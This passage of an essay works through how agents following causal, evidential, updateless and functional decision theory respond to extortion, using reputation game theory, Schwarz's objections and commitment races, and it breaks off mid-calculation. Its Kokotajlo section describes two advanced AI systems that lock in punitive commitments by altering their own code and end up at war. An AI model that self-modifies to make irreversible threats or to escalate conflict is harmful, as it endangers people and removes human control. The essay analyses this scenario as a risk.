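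Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. It would prefer that the researcher had never released the virus, but nothing it does now can change that. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw that the agent would pay, so an agent that was sure to refuse would have lost nothing.

CDT instead recommends committing to refuse if the agent can do so before the researcher obtains its code. The commitment would cause the researcher to find a refuser's code and give up the plan. A CDT agent would even pay to make this commitment. Its preferences are the same at both times, but by the time the demand arrives, refusing can no longer prevent the release.

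### When refusing today prevents a demand tomorrow

In the daily demand, if M judges T by T's past responses, T's refusal today makes M less likely to keep asking. A CDT agent counts this like any other effect of its choice.

We can use Christiano's figures to calculate how long such an agent should hold out, which he didn't do. Suppose M gives up for good after n refusals in a row, and T discounts each day by a factor δ. With δ = 0.9, losing a dollar tomorrow is as bad for T as losing 90 cents today. This could be because T is impatient, or because there is a 10% chance each day that its dealings with M will end anyway.

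- Paying every day costs T 100 + 100δ + 100δ² + …, which adds up to 100/(1 − δ).
- Refusing until M gives up costs T 150(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ).

Refusing is better if 150(1 − δⁿ) is less than 100, or equivalently if δⁿ is greater than 1/3. With δ = 0.9, T should refuse if M will give up after ten refusals or fewer. With δ = 0.99, T should refuse if M will give up after 109 or fewer.

T has no reason to abandon the plan halfway. After four of the ten refusals, it has only six more attacks to endure and as much to gain as before. A CDT agent can therefore carry out the plan without committing to it in advance.

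M can make T less willing to hold out by asking for less. If the attack still costs T $150, the limits are:

| Daily demand | δⁿ must be greater than | Most refusals worth making at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2/3 | 3 | 40 |
| $100 | 1/3 | 10 | 109 |
| $140 | 1/15 | 25 | 269 |

Impatience alone would rarely make T pay. If T discounted the future by 5% a year and expected to stay in business indefinitely, it should be willing to endure daily attacks for 22 years, provided it was certain that M would then stop. In practice, if T pays, the reason is much more likely to be doubt that M will ever stop.

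### A manipulator that may never give up

Let q be the probability that M is a committed manipulator, one that keeps punishing however often T refuses. T can plan to refuse n times and then start paying if another request arrives the next day. This is better than paying from the start if δⁿ > 1/(3 − 2q). If q = 0.5, T should hold out for at most six refusals at δ = 0.9 and 68 at δ = 0.99. If q = 0.9, the limits are one refusal at δ = 0.9 and 18 at δ = 0.99.

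If T is certain that M is committed, no number of refusals is worthwhile, and a CDT agent pays on the first day. Refusing can still be worthwhile if other would-be extorters are watching. It costs T an extra $50 a day, so it would have to prevent more than one further $100 demand every two days.

T also needs enough time to benefit from a reputation, so a company that is about to close would gain little from one. Without discounting, the number of days T has left must be more than one and a half times the number of days M will hold out.

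### A known last day

Refusing can fail even in a long interaction if both sides know when it will end. The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a game about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

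The game has the same structure as the daily demand if M decides each day whether to send a request and an attack automatically follows a refusal:

| Chain store | Daily demand | Result for T | Result for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | M sends no request | $0 | $0 |
| The rival enters and the chain tolerates it | M sends a request and T pays | −$100 | +$100 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | M sends a request, T refuses and the attack follows | −$150 | −$500 |

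Suppose both sides know that M can send no requests after day 30.

1. On day 30, T has no later requests to prevent, so it pays. M knows this and sends the request.
2. On day 29, T knows that M will send a request the next day whatever happens, so refusing gains it nothing and it pays again.
3. The same reasoning applies to day 28 and every earlier day, so T pays all thirty times.

This depends on M reasoning the same way. If M instead stops after ten refusals, T can still save money by refusing from day 1, whether or not there is a last day.

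M is vulnerable to the same argument if it decides afresh each day whether to attack. On the last day, an attack would cost M $500 and couldn't lead to any more payments, so M wouldn't attack and T could safely refuse. An attack on the day before would then be pointless too, and so on back to the first day, so T would never pay. A known last day therefore hurts whichever side has to accept losses to maintain its reputation.

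Few people would expect either side to behave like this. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called the disagreement between plausible behaviour and game theory "disturbing", and thought that explaining people's behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality. In the lecture notes *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st rival should do if the chain has fought each of the first hundred, contrary to the backward argument.

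### A small doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, offered a solution that doesn't require anyone to be less rational. They assumed rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early rivals, because tolerating even one would prove it was ordinary. The rivals expect this and stay out until near the end. In one of their examples, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps rivals out while more than ten rounds remain.

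The daily demand fits Kreps and Wilson's model, and M is even easier to deter, because its requests lose money once T refuses more than one time in six. By their formula, M sends no request with n days left if the chance that T is the kind of agent that always refuses is greater than (1/6)ⁿ. If that chance is one in a thousand, M sends no requests until the last three days.

To see why, suppose M did send a request early on, expecting T to pay. A refusal would surprise M and make it much more confident that T was a born refuser. An ordinary T would gain from this, so it would refuse, and M's expectation would be wrong.

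Kreps and Wilson also considered discounting. With these figures, an ordinary T gives in to the first request if δ is below 1/3. This matches the earlier calculation, in which refusing even an M that gives up after one refusal is worthwhile only if δ is above 1/3.

Paul Milgrom pointed out that rivals have a reason to stay out even if they all know that the chain dislikes price wars, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The chain might then fight to maintain a reputation for toughness. Selten's argument requires everyone to know that the chain dislikes price wars, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on, which is seldom true of real extorters and their targets.

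### When T is patient and its opponents aren't

If there is no last day, T can rely on a more general result. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but has seen everything that happened before. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. Then, if that player is patient enough, its average payoff in any equilibrium is at least close to what the commitment would have earned it.

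Wolitzky explains the proof by counting how often a refusal can surprise the extorters. Suppose a series of extorters initially believe there is a 0.1% chance that T always refuses. They send a request only if they think the chance of a refusal is below 1/6, so by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies their confidence that T always refuses by more than six. It rises to more than 0.6%, then 3.6%, then 21.6%. That is above 1/6, so nobody sends a fourth request. T is left alone after three attacks, which cost it $450.

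Levine and Fudenberg noted that the result needs modifying when the players don't move at the same time, because opponents may never see what the long-lived player would have done. For example, a shop that would serve customers well can't prove it if nobody comes in. T doesn't have this problem, because people fail to learn whether it would refuse only on days when nobody makes a request, which is what T wants.

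The same theorem can work in M's favor if M is the player who stays in the game. If M meets a series of targets who each face it once and know its record, it can establish a reputation for punishing and collect nearly $100 from each. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly argued that it may be rational for a company threatened by several competitors to attack the early ones at a loss, because the resulting reputation deters the others.

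These results assume that observers draw the right conclusion from what they see. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, shows that reputation effects can disappear completely if short-lived opponents are even slightly too sceptical that commitment explains the signals they observe. For example, if would-be extorters attributed T's refusals to lost messages or random experiments, T would keep suffering attacks without gaining a reputation for refusing.

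### When both sides are patient

A patient M has to consider whether T will refuse today, and may also worry about how T would respond if M changed its behaviour. Wolitzky gives the example of a player who suspects that its opponent will keep taking the same action only until the player adapts to it, and will then start punishing. Seeing the same action repeatedly can't remove this suspicion, because the player hasn't adapted yet.

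This can lead to low payoffs even in a game where the players want the same thing. Pei (2023), in *Multiple Long-Run Players*, presents an example from Cripps and Thomas (1997) in which both players get 1 if they coordinate on a particular pair of actions and 0 otherwise. One player may be committed to its half of the pair. If both players are equally patient and the chance of commitment is small enough, there is still an equilibrium in which that player gets almost nothing. The other player delays doing her half because she fears later punishment if she does it in a round when her partner doesn't.

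Refusing extortion should be easier than this. M can always get $0 by sending no requests, and it can't get more from a T that always refuses. Wolitzky reports that a reputation of this kind works if the player who has it is much more patient than the opponent. Pei describes a result by Chan (2000) that reputation effects fail between equally patient players, except in two classes of games. In one of them, "strictly conflicting interests", one player's best outcome holds the other to the minimum it can guarantee itself. The daily demand seems to belong to this class if attacks automatically follow refusals.

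But M may also have a reputation to defend. Kreps and Wilson also studied a long contest in which each side suspects that the other might be truly stubborn. Once the fight has begun, each player who isn't stubborn has a small chance of giving in each round and otherwise keeps fighting. Both may take losses they could have foreseen from the start. In the daily demand, M loses more than T from each further day of the contest, but this doesn't help T if M really is stubborn.

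### A manipulator that has read T's design

In all these cases, T's refusals work by changing what M knows about T. An M that has already read T's design doesn't need to look at T's record. If M can see that T follows CDT and has δ = 0.9, it knows that T will pay anyone who is certain to hold out for at least eleven refusals. If M can bind itself to hold out that long and make sure T knows, T will pay on the first day and M won't have to attack.

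A CDT agent could try to fix this by changing its own design. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains that such an agent would modify itself to resist anyone who examines it after the change, because the change would affect what they find. But the agent would still give in to anyone who predicts its behavior from an earlier version of its code.

The paper calls the resulting problem retro blackmail. The virus and the sums of money are the same as before, but the researcher now has the agent's original source code. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and works out from the original code whether the agent will install the patch.

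If the agent is the kind that installs the patch, the researcher will foresee this and won't release the virus. But a CDT agent doesn't install it, because it reasons as follows:

1. The researcher's prediction depends on what a copy of the original code would do.
2. The agent's decision about the patch has no causal effect on that copy.
3. If the copy would install the patch, there will be no virus, and the agent doesn't need the patch.
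4. If the copy wouldn't install it, the researcher will release the virus, and a patched agent will lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

The patch therefore never seems to help and may cost $50 million. If the agent is certain that the copy would leave itself unpatched, it would pay $49 million to avoid the patch. If it thought this only 50% likely, it would pay up to about $25 million. It would make the same decision even if it could choose before the researcher obtained the original code, since its decision wouldn't change that code either.

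According to the paper, the mistake is to treat the copy's decision as independent of the agent's. The copy runs the same reasoning, so it will reach the same conclusion. Taking this connection into account would require a different decision theory, and a CDT agent won't modify itself to do so for predictions based on its past code.

### Evidential decision theory

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also pays once the virus is out, because it too takes the release as given. Against an M that judges T by its record, it has the same reasons to refuse as a CDT agent, and refusing today is also evidence that it will refuse tomorrow. But an EDT agent is vulnerable to a trick that doesn't work on a CDT agent.

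In the paper's evidential blackmail problem, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse, and explains this in the message. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't change whether there is a scandal. The agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, counting payments and scandals, while the one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

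### Learners when the world responds to their policy

The simple learners described earlier don't explicitly follow any decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what such learners end up doing when outcomes depend on their policy as well as their action. One example is a self-driving car. If it drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which days those are, and caution looks worthwhile. But once other drivers know that these cars are always cautious, they may start cutting in front of them.

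Bell and colleagues proved that a learner that rates individual actions can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it explores less and less without ever stopping. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to changes in policy, but it may not be the best policy.

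In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner can take one closed box or take that box together with another whose contents are visible. A predictor fills the closed box only if it expects the learner to take only that box. Whatever the predictor expects, taking both boxes earns 5 points more. But a learner that always takes only the closed box earns 10 points a round, while one that always takes both earns 5. Always taking both is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on taking only the closed box.

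We can describe extortion in the same way. Suppose T decides each morning whether to pay if asked, and the chance of a request equals the chance that T's policy would pay. Always refusing costs T nothing, while always paying costs $100 a day. Always refusing is ratifiable, but only because T then gets no requests, so both actions cost nothing. If T pays on a random 5% of days to explore, requests arrive on 5% of days. Paying then costs an average of $5 a day and refusing $7.50, so accurate estimates favour paying. The theorem doesn't rule out that T learns to refuse, but exploration pushes it towards paying.

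Sometimes learners don't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever city he predicts the learner will choose, so the best policy is to choose each of the two cities with equal probability. This is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that mostly takes its top-rated action can't settle on it, because it always favours one city. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, learners whose choice probabilities changed gradually with their ratings of the actions reliably found the best policy, if they reduced their exploration slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, against an opponent that copied the learner's probabilities. The learners kept switching between actions over longer and longer periods, though Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that this would continue for ever.

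Learners behave differently if they assign values to whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier researchers usually found that such learners come to use the policy with the highest expected payoff as EDT calculates it. In the extortion example, T would then compare losing $100 a day by always paying with losing nothing by always refusing. It would learn to refuse if it tried each policy long enough for M's requests to change in response.

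## Why does updateless decision theory refuse, and is it right to?

A learner that compares whole policies can find out by trial and error that refusing keeps extorters away. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) compares them by reasoning, and can do so before it has met an extorter. When a demand arrives, it follows the policy it judged best beforehand, even if another response would now leave it better off.

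UDT also has an unusual account of what a choice affects. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an agent as a program S that takes an input X, containing everything it remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. The choice of Y determines the result in every program that runs S, or a logically equivalent procedure, on the same input. Dai treated the world as a program that may contain S in several places, and proposed that the agent choose the output with the best results across all of them.

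M's forecast can be one of these places. If M runs an accurate model of T, T's procedure runs in the model before M decides whether to send a demand, and runs again in T if the demand arrives.

Dai's first example was a problem called counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and has just seen heads. Paying now gains it nothing, but an agent whose policy is to pay ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent whose policy is to refuse always ends up with $100. A UDT agent pays, because it still counts the tails case after seeing heads.

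An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Its best policy is to set the probability of red to the share of the remaining balls that are red, so its predictions change after each draw as they would with ordinary updating.

In the 2009 version, the agent chose only the best output for the input it had received. In the later version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, it rates every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

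EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here U(E) is the value of outcome E, and M(f, E) is how likely that outcome is if the agent uses f. The agent finds the mapping, or policy, with the highest total and applies it to whatever input arrives. Choosing a whole policy helps when the outputs for different inputs must be coordinated. Suppose two of T's offices receive the same offer, and T profits only if exactly one accepts. Two offices that reason alike but choose separately may both accept, but under a shared policy the northern office can accept while the southern one declines. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this later form of the theory, in which the agent uses its prior beliefs to judge which policy is best.

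### From giving in to being extorted

Suppose M can model T accurately and sends the daily demand only if it expects T to pay. T can then reason as follows:

1. M's model of T and T itself work out the answer to the same question, namely what T does when it receives a demand.
2. Unless M has made a mistake, they reach the same answer.
3. If the answer is "pay", M sends the demand and T loses $100.
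4. If the answer is "refuse", M sends nothing and T loses nothing.

T therefore does better if the answer is "refuse". The answer stays the same even if a demand arrives, because T is still working out the same question.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". A coincidental match doesn't count. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in place of the first wouldn't have changed the colour of the second. Likewise, T's refusal can protect T only if M's decision depends on what T would do.

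The difference from causal decision theory (CDT) shows up in the formulas for CDT and functional decision theory (FDT). Leaving out some notation, the agent chooses the act a that maximises:

- under CDT, E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- under FDT, E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed. P contains the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of which variables depend on which. The operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables that depend on it.

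A CDT agent compares its options by supposing different values of ACT, its own physical act. M made its forecast earlier and the act can't cause it, so the forecast is the same for every option. An FDT agent instead supposes different outputs of its decision procedure. Its act and M's forecast both depend on that output, so both change with it.

The two agents also treat the demand differently. A CDT agent takes it as a fixed fact, which its formula includes as OBS = x. In the FDT formula, x only identifies which output the agent is choosing, namely its response to a demand. An FDT agent that has received a demand can therefore compare paying with a situation in which the demand never came.

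### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares analyze a case called mechanical blackmail, which resembles counterfactual blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, it notifies the agent, and only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

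Once the message arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay here too. An FDT agent refuses, so a perfect predictor never blackmails it.

If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay, the best policy depends on how often this happens:

| Chance of blackmailing a refuser by mistake | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuses |
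| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent would pay, but the figure should probably be 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

If the blackmailer predicts wrongly 0.09% of the time, an FDT agent refuses to pay even after receiving the blackmail message, when it knows that the prediction was wrong and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. It refuses because the same policy protects it in the far more common cases where the blackmailer predicts correctly and leaves it alone.

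### What the refusal depends on

We can extend this calculation to any demand. Let D be the payment and H the harm that follows a refusal. Let a be the chance that T receives a demand if its policy is to pay, and b the chance if its policy is to refuse. Refusing is the better policy if

b × H < a × D

or equivalently if b/a < D/H. In mechanical blackmail, D/H is 1/1,000, so the blackmailer has to be more than a thousand times as likely to target a payer as a refuser. In the daily demand, D/H is 2/3. Refusing is then better as long as it makes M more than a third less likely to target T, so even a rather poor predictor gives T enough reason to refuse.

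If T's policy makes no difference to M, a and b are equal, and T does better by paying whenever the payment is less than the harm. Suppose someone long ago built a machine that sends a demand to every company in town and attacks those that don't pay. The builder predicted nothing about T, and nobody will switch the machine off. T loses $150 if its policy is to refuse and $100 if its policy is to pay, so a UDT agent pays.

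This machine is a committed manipulator, and T may not know whether it is facing one. Suppose that a share q of manipulators would demand money and punish refusals whatever T's policy was, while the rest approach T only if they expect T to pay. If each makes at most one demand, a policy of refusing costs T an average of $150 × q per manipulator, and a policy of paying costs $100. T should therefore refuse if q is less than 2/3. Refusing costs an average of $75 if q = 0.5, but $120 if q = 0.8, so a UDT agent would pay in the second case.

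If T pays every manipulator that is clearly committed, the others have a reason to commit themselves too. Suppose 1% of manipulators are committed at first. Refusing everyone costs T an average of $1.50 per manipulator, but if T pays the committed ones, the other 99% may also commit, and T could lose $100 to each of them. These new commitments are policy-dependent, because M would not have made them if it had expected T to refuse. A UDT agent therefore has to consider why M is committed. It pays the old machine, but may refuse an M that read T's code and then bound itself to attack, even though both will attack if it refuses.

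It can also matter how many targets reason the way T does. If T is the only one of the twenty targets in Armstrong's example to refuse, it would have lost less by paying. But if all twenty reason the same way, T can treat its choice as deciding all twenty responses. If T then refuses, an M that foresees this has no reason to attack any of them.

### Schwarz's objection

Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, called FDT's recommendations in such cases "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, a blackmailer will keep a ruinous secret of yours if you pay $1, once. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so even an FDT agent might receive the demand. Schwarz thought you should obviously pay.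 People who refuse may seldom be blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

The example works only if the blackmailer almost never targets refusers. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer is more than a million times as likely to target a payer as a refuser. If the blackmailer targets even one refuser in a thousand by mistake, the agent pays. A commenter similarly argued in 2022 that an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand if some blackmailers act unconditionally. Schwarz agreed, but replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough that an FDT agent would refuse. The example therefore still works, but we can learn little from it about ordinary extorters, who make many more mistakes.

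Schwarz also questioned whether FDT agents do better, since this depends on how we measure success. Suppose 10,000 agents face the mechanical blackmail case, and the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09%. If they all have a policy of paying, she targets all of them and they lose $10 million in total. If they all have a policy of refusing, she targets nine by mistake and they lose $9 million. The refusers do better as a group, but each of those nine would have saved $999,000 by paying.

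One defender argued in 2019 that the group result is what counts, because FDT agents seldom end up in the situations where they do worse. Schwarz accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average. But he thought it fairer to compare how the theories perform across many decision problems, regardless of how an agent came to face each one. CDT agents generally do better by that measure, though he admitted he couldn't prove it was the right one.

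Whether an engineer should build an FDT agent also depends on the environment, since somebody might offer good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a problem unfair, because it punishes agents for how they decide instead of for what they do. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in fair problems, and say they still lack a precise definition of fairness. Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition would make FDT always do best.

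Another defence, which a commenter quoted to Schwarz in 2020, is that you might not be the real target but the version of you that the blackmailer imagines in order to predict your answer, in which case refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. The defence also seems to require a very detailed prediction. If M merely guesses from T's reputation that T will pay, M hasn't imagined a T who could wonder whether he is real.

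### Which decisions count as the same?

Schwarz also objected to taking into account what the same decision procedure does elsewhere. In his example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

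A commenter objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs a reason to believe that his father did. The disagreement is partly about which dependences belong in the graph G. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general method for working these out, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. T would face the same problem if it had to decide whether M's rough forecast depends on T's reasoning or merely happens to agree with it.

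The formula itself has a further difficulty. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it returns "refuse", it could no more return "pay" than 6288 + 1048 could equal something other than 7336. Yet to compare its options, an FDT agent has to consider what would follow if it did return "pay". Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no full account of such reasoning, but note that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be false. People also manage to think about how their choices bear on what others predict. T may need only this everyday ability to handle the daily demand, since it only has to judge whether M would have approached a target that refuses.

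### Pride

Schwarz suggested a different way to build an agent that resists blackmail. It can follow CDT, provided it cares about something besides money, such as not giving in. Suppose T hates giving in to M as much as it would hate losing another $60. Paying then costs T the equivalent of $160 and refusing costs $150, so T refuses. If M knows this, it has no reason to send a demand.

Pride protects T without T having to suppose that a function returns a different output, but a proud T can't easily take account of how M became committed. If T feels the same $60 of resentment towards the old machine, it refuses to pay that too and loses an extra $50 each time, whereas a UDT agent would pay. Perhaps T would resent a machine less than a person. In the experiment described earlier, students cooperated more with an extortionate program when they knew it was a program.

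### A theory of commitment

Schwarz and his opponents disagree about what T should do once the demand has arrived. If T can bind itself before M makes its prediction, CDT also recommends committing to refuse. A recent proposal builds on this by treating theories like UDT and FDT as theories about commitment instead of rivals to CDT. The agent makes one general commitment now: to act from then on in whatever way it would have been best to have committed to. It then refuses wherever an FDT agent would, without having to claim that refusing is the rational choice at that moment or that its choice affects an earlier prediction. It refuses to keep its commitment, much as someone might get up early because they resolved to the night before.

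Yudkowsky and Soares already describe FDT agents as acting as they would have precommitted to act, but they want to call this rational. They argue that a theory can't be the right account of rational choice if, like CDT, it advises agents to stop following it as soon as possible. They add that separate commitments take foresight and can use up resources, and that an FDT agent doesn't need them.

For extortion, the commitment reading seems enough, because M needs to know only whether T will refuse, not whether refusing is rational. So T is right to become an agent that refuses policy-dependent demands, if it can, even if Schwarz is right about what such an agent should do after M has made a mistake. T must then refuse even after such mistakes, since M would exploit any exceptions it expected T to make.

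A new commitment can't help T if M predicts T's behaviour from an older version of T's code, as in retro blackmail. T also has to work out which commitment would have been best, and this depends on what M has committed to.

### Commitment races

M can also gain by binding itself, and it may do so before T does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described how this can turn into a race to commit first. He considered agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care whether someone's past malice created the situation. He called such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation.

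His simplest example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve or crash. If both throw away their steering wheels at the same time, they crash.

In the daily demand, the race might look like this:

| | M punishes every refusal | M leaves refusers alone |
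|---|---|---|
| T refuses everyone | T −$150, M −$500 | Both $0 |
| T pays only a committed M | T −$100, M +$100 | Both $0 |

If M knows that T refuses everyone and won't change, M does best to leave T alone. If T knows that M punishes every refusal and won't change, T does best to give in. So each side wants the other to adapt.

Kokotajlo stressed that being first in such a race depends on what each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Even if T adopted its policy a year before M did, M can still dictate the outcome if T's policy is to pay anyone who is already committed.

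UDT doesn't determine which side adapts to the other, because both can follow it and choose the best policy according to their own prior beliefs. Suppose T believes that only 10% of manipulators would go on punishing a target that refuses everyone. T expects refusing to cost $15 on average, whereas a policy of paying committed manipulators would cost $100 if they all committed in response. M believes that 90% of targets would pay a committed extorter and the other 10% would refuse, so it expects commitment to earn 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40 on average. T therefore commits to refusing and M commits to punishing. Neither can back down when they meet, so T loses $150 and M loses $500.

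Kokotajlo argued that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent that does this early may not know enough to choose those commitments well. He imagined two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely, but use slightly different formulas for dividing gains fairly. Years later they meet, each treats the other's demands as bullying, and they end up at war. Both would have been better off learning more first, but each had a reason to commit before the other did. Kokotajlo wasn't certain this would be a big problem in practice, but he thought it could be worse for AI systems than for people, since a program can make a lasting commitment by altering its own code.

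An agent could defend itself by making its own commitment before it studies the other side, so that the other side's plans can't influence it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, originally relied on this idea, but its author then reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The paper now claims only that its proposed solution might still stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Two commitments overlap if, for example, one side insists on 55% of a sum of money and the other on 50%. Extortion leaves less room for this kind of compromise if T has committed to paying nothing.

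T could instead try to give M a reason to make a better commitment. M does best to become visibly stubborn if T pays whoever is most stubborn, but to commit to fair dealing if T refuses extorters and trades on good terms with anyone who visibly deals fairly. This works only if M considers T's policy before fixing its own.

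## What must an agent recognise before it can refuse?

Christiano described the updateless agent's reason to refuse as a logical link from "I give in to extortion" to "I get extorted". Implicit extortion involves the same link, but the target T can act on it only if T knows it exists. Christiano therefore thought that even an agent with a good decision theory probably has to recognise implicit extortion to avoid it.

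### How an updateless agent ends up giving in

In the hidden smear campaign, giving up a change to its product costs T $100 and a protest costs it $150. Suppose T follows UDT and expects 100 chances to change its product. In T's model of the world, a protest follows every change and there are no protests otherwise, which fits everything T has seen.

1. T considers two policies, always making the change and never making it.
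2. According to the model, 100 changes would lead to 100 protests and cost $15,000. Making no changes would cost $10,000.
3. T checks whether its policy affects anything else, such as somebody's forecast of what it will do. The model contains no such forecast. In the model, protests depend only on whether T has just changed the product.
4. T decides never to make changes, which is what M wanted.

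T has applied UDT correctly, but to an incomplete model. The diagrams in MacDermott and colleagues help to show what is missing. They give each variable a "mechanism", the rule that determines how it responds to other variables. The mechanism for T's choice is T's policy. In their diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the rule the predictor uses. T's model of the smear campaign needs a similar arrow from T's policy to the rule that determines when protests happen.

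Without this arrow, T's policy can affect protests only through T's own acts, so an FDT agent reaches the same conclusion as a CDT agent and leaves the product alone.

### Four things to find out

T usually has to establish four things before it has good reason to add the arrow:

- Its refusals bring about the harm and don't merely coincide with it.
- An agent produces the harm.
- That agent acts as it does because it expects T to give in.
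- T would be better off if others expected it to refuse.

Suppose T changes its product every January and always gets complaints that month. The customers may be complaining about their annual bills, which also arrive in January. T would then lose $150 whether or not it changed the product, and giving up the change would cost it another $100.

Even if the changes do cause the losses, there may be no agent imposing them. The new version might crash on old phones, and T would have to pay $150 in refunds. T can't stop the crashes by becoming known for ignoring them.

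Recognising that an agent is behind the harm isn't enough either. A campaigner may have vowed to organise a protest whenever any company in town changes a product, regardless of what he expects the company to do next. He is a committed manipulator, but the harm he does is policy-independent, so T should treat him as it treats the crashes.

An agent may be a trading partner even if it acts because it expects T to give in. Suppose a shop has a contract to sell T's product, and the contract is worth $400 to T each season. If T changes the recipe, the shop takes the product off its shelves for a week, which costs T $150. The shop uses this penalty because it expects it to keep T to the agreed recipe. If the shop had expected T to change the recipe anyway, it wouldn't have signed the contract, and T would have lost the $400.

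The table shows T's result for each chance to make a change, assuming that others know its policy:

| What is behind the losses | T's policy is to leave the product alone | T's policy is to change it | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that arrive at the same time | −$250 | −$150 | Change it |
| Crashes on old phones | −$100 | −$150 | Leave it alone |
| A campaigner who never gives up | −$100 | −$150 | Leave it alone |
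| A shop enforcing its contract | +$300 | $0 | Leave it alone |
| M, who targets only companies that give in | −$100 | $0 | Change it |

A UDT agent needs only to compare the two policies, and could do this without identifying M. If T found that otherwise similar companies known for ignoring protests seldom faced any, it would have a reason to refuse. It wouldn't need to know whether one rival or several were behind the protests, or whether anyone had planned them. But T will seldom have such evidence, and will usually have to work out who is causing the harm and why.

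### How sure does T have to be?

Let π be the probability that the harm is policy-dependent. Christiano didn't say how large π has to be before T should refuse, but we can calculate it from his figures. The calculation resembles the earlier one for committed manipulators, except that it also allows for harm that no manipulator caused.

If policy-dependent harm never occurs when T's policy is to refuse, refusing costs T an average of $150 × (1 − π) and giving in costs $100, so T should refuse if π is greater than 1/3. T can therefore have good reason to refuse before it has recognised the extortion, even if it thinks extortion is less likely than not.

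M may need some time to discover that T won't give in. If it would punish the first 10 of 100 refusals and then stop, refusing costs T $1,500 if the harm is policy-dependent and $15,000 if it isn't. Giving in all 100 times costs $10,000. Refusing is now better if

1,500 × π + 15,000 × (1 − π) < 10,000

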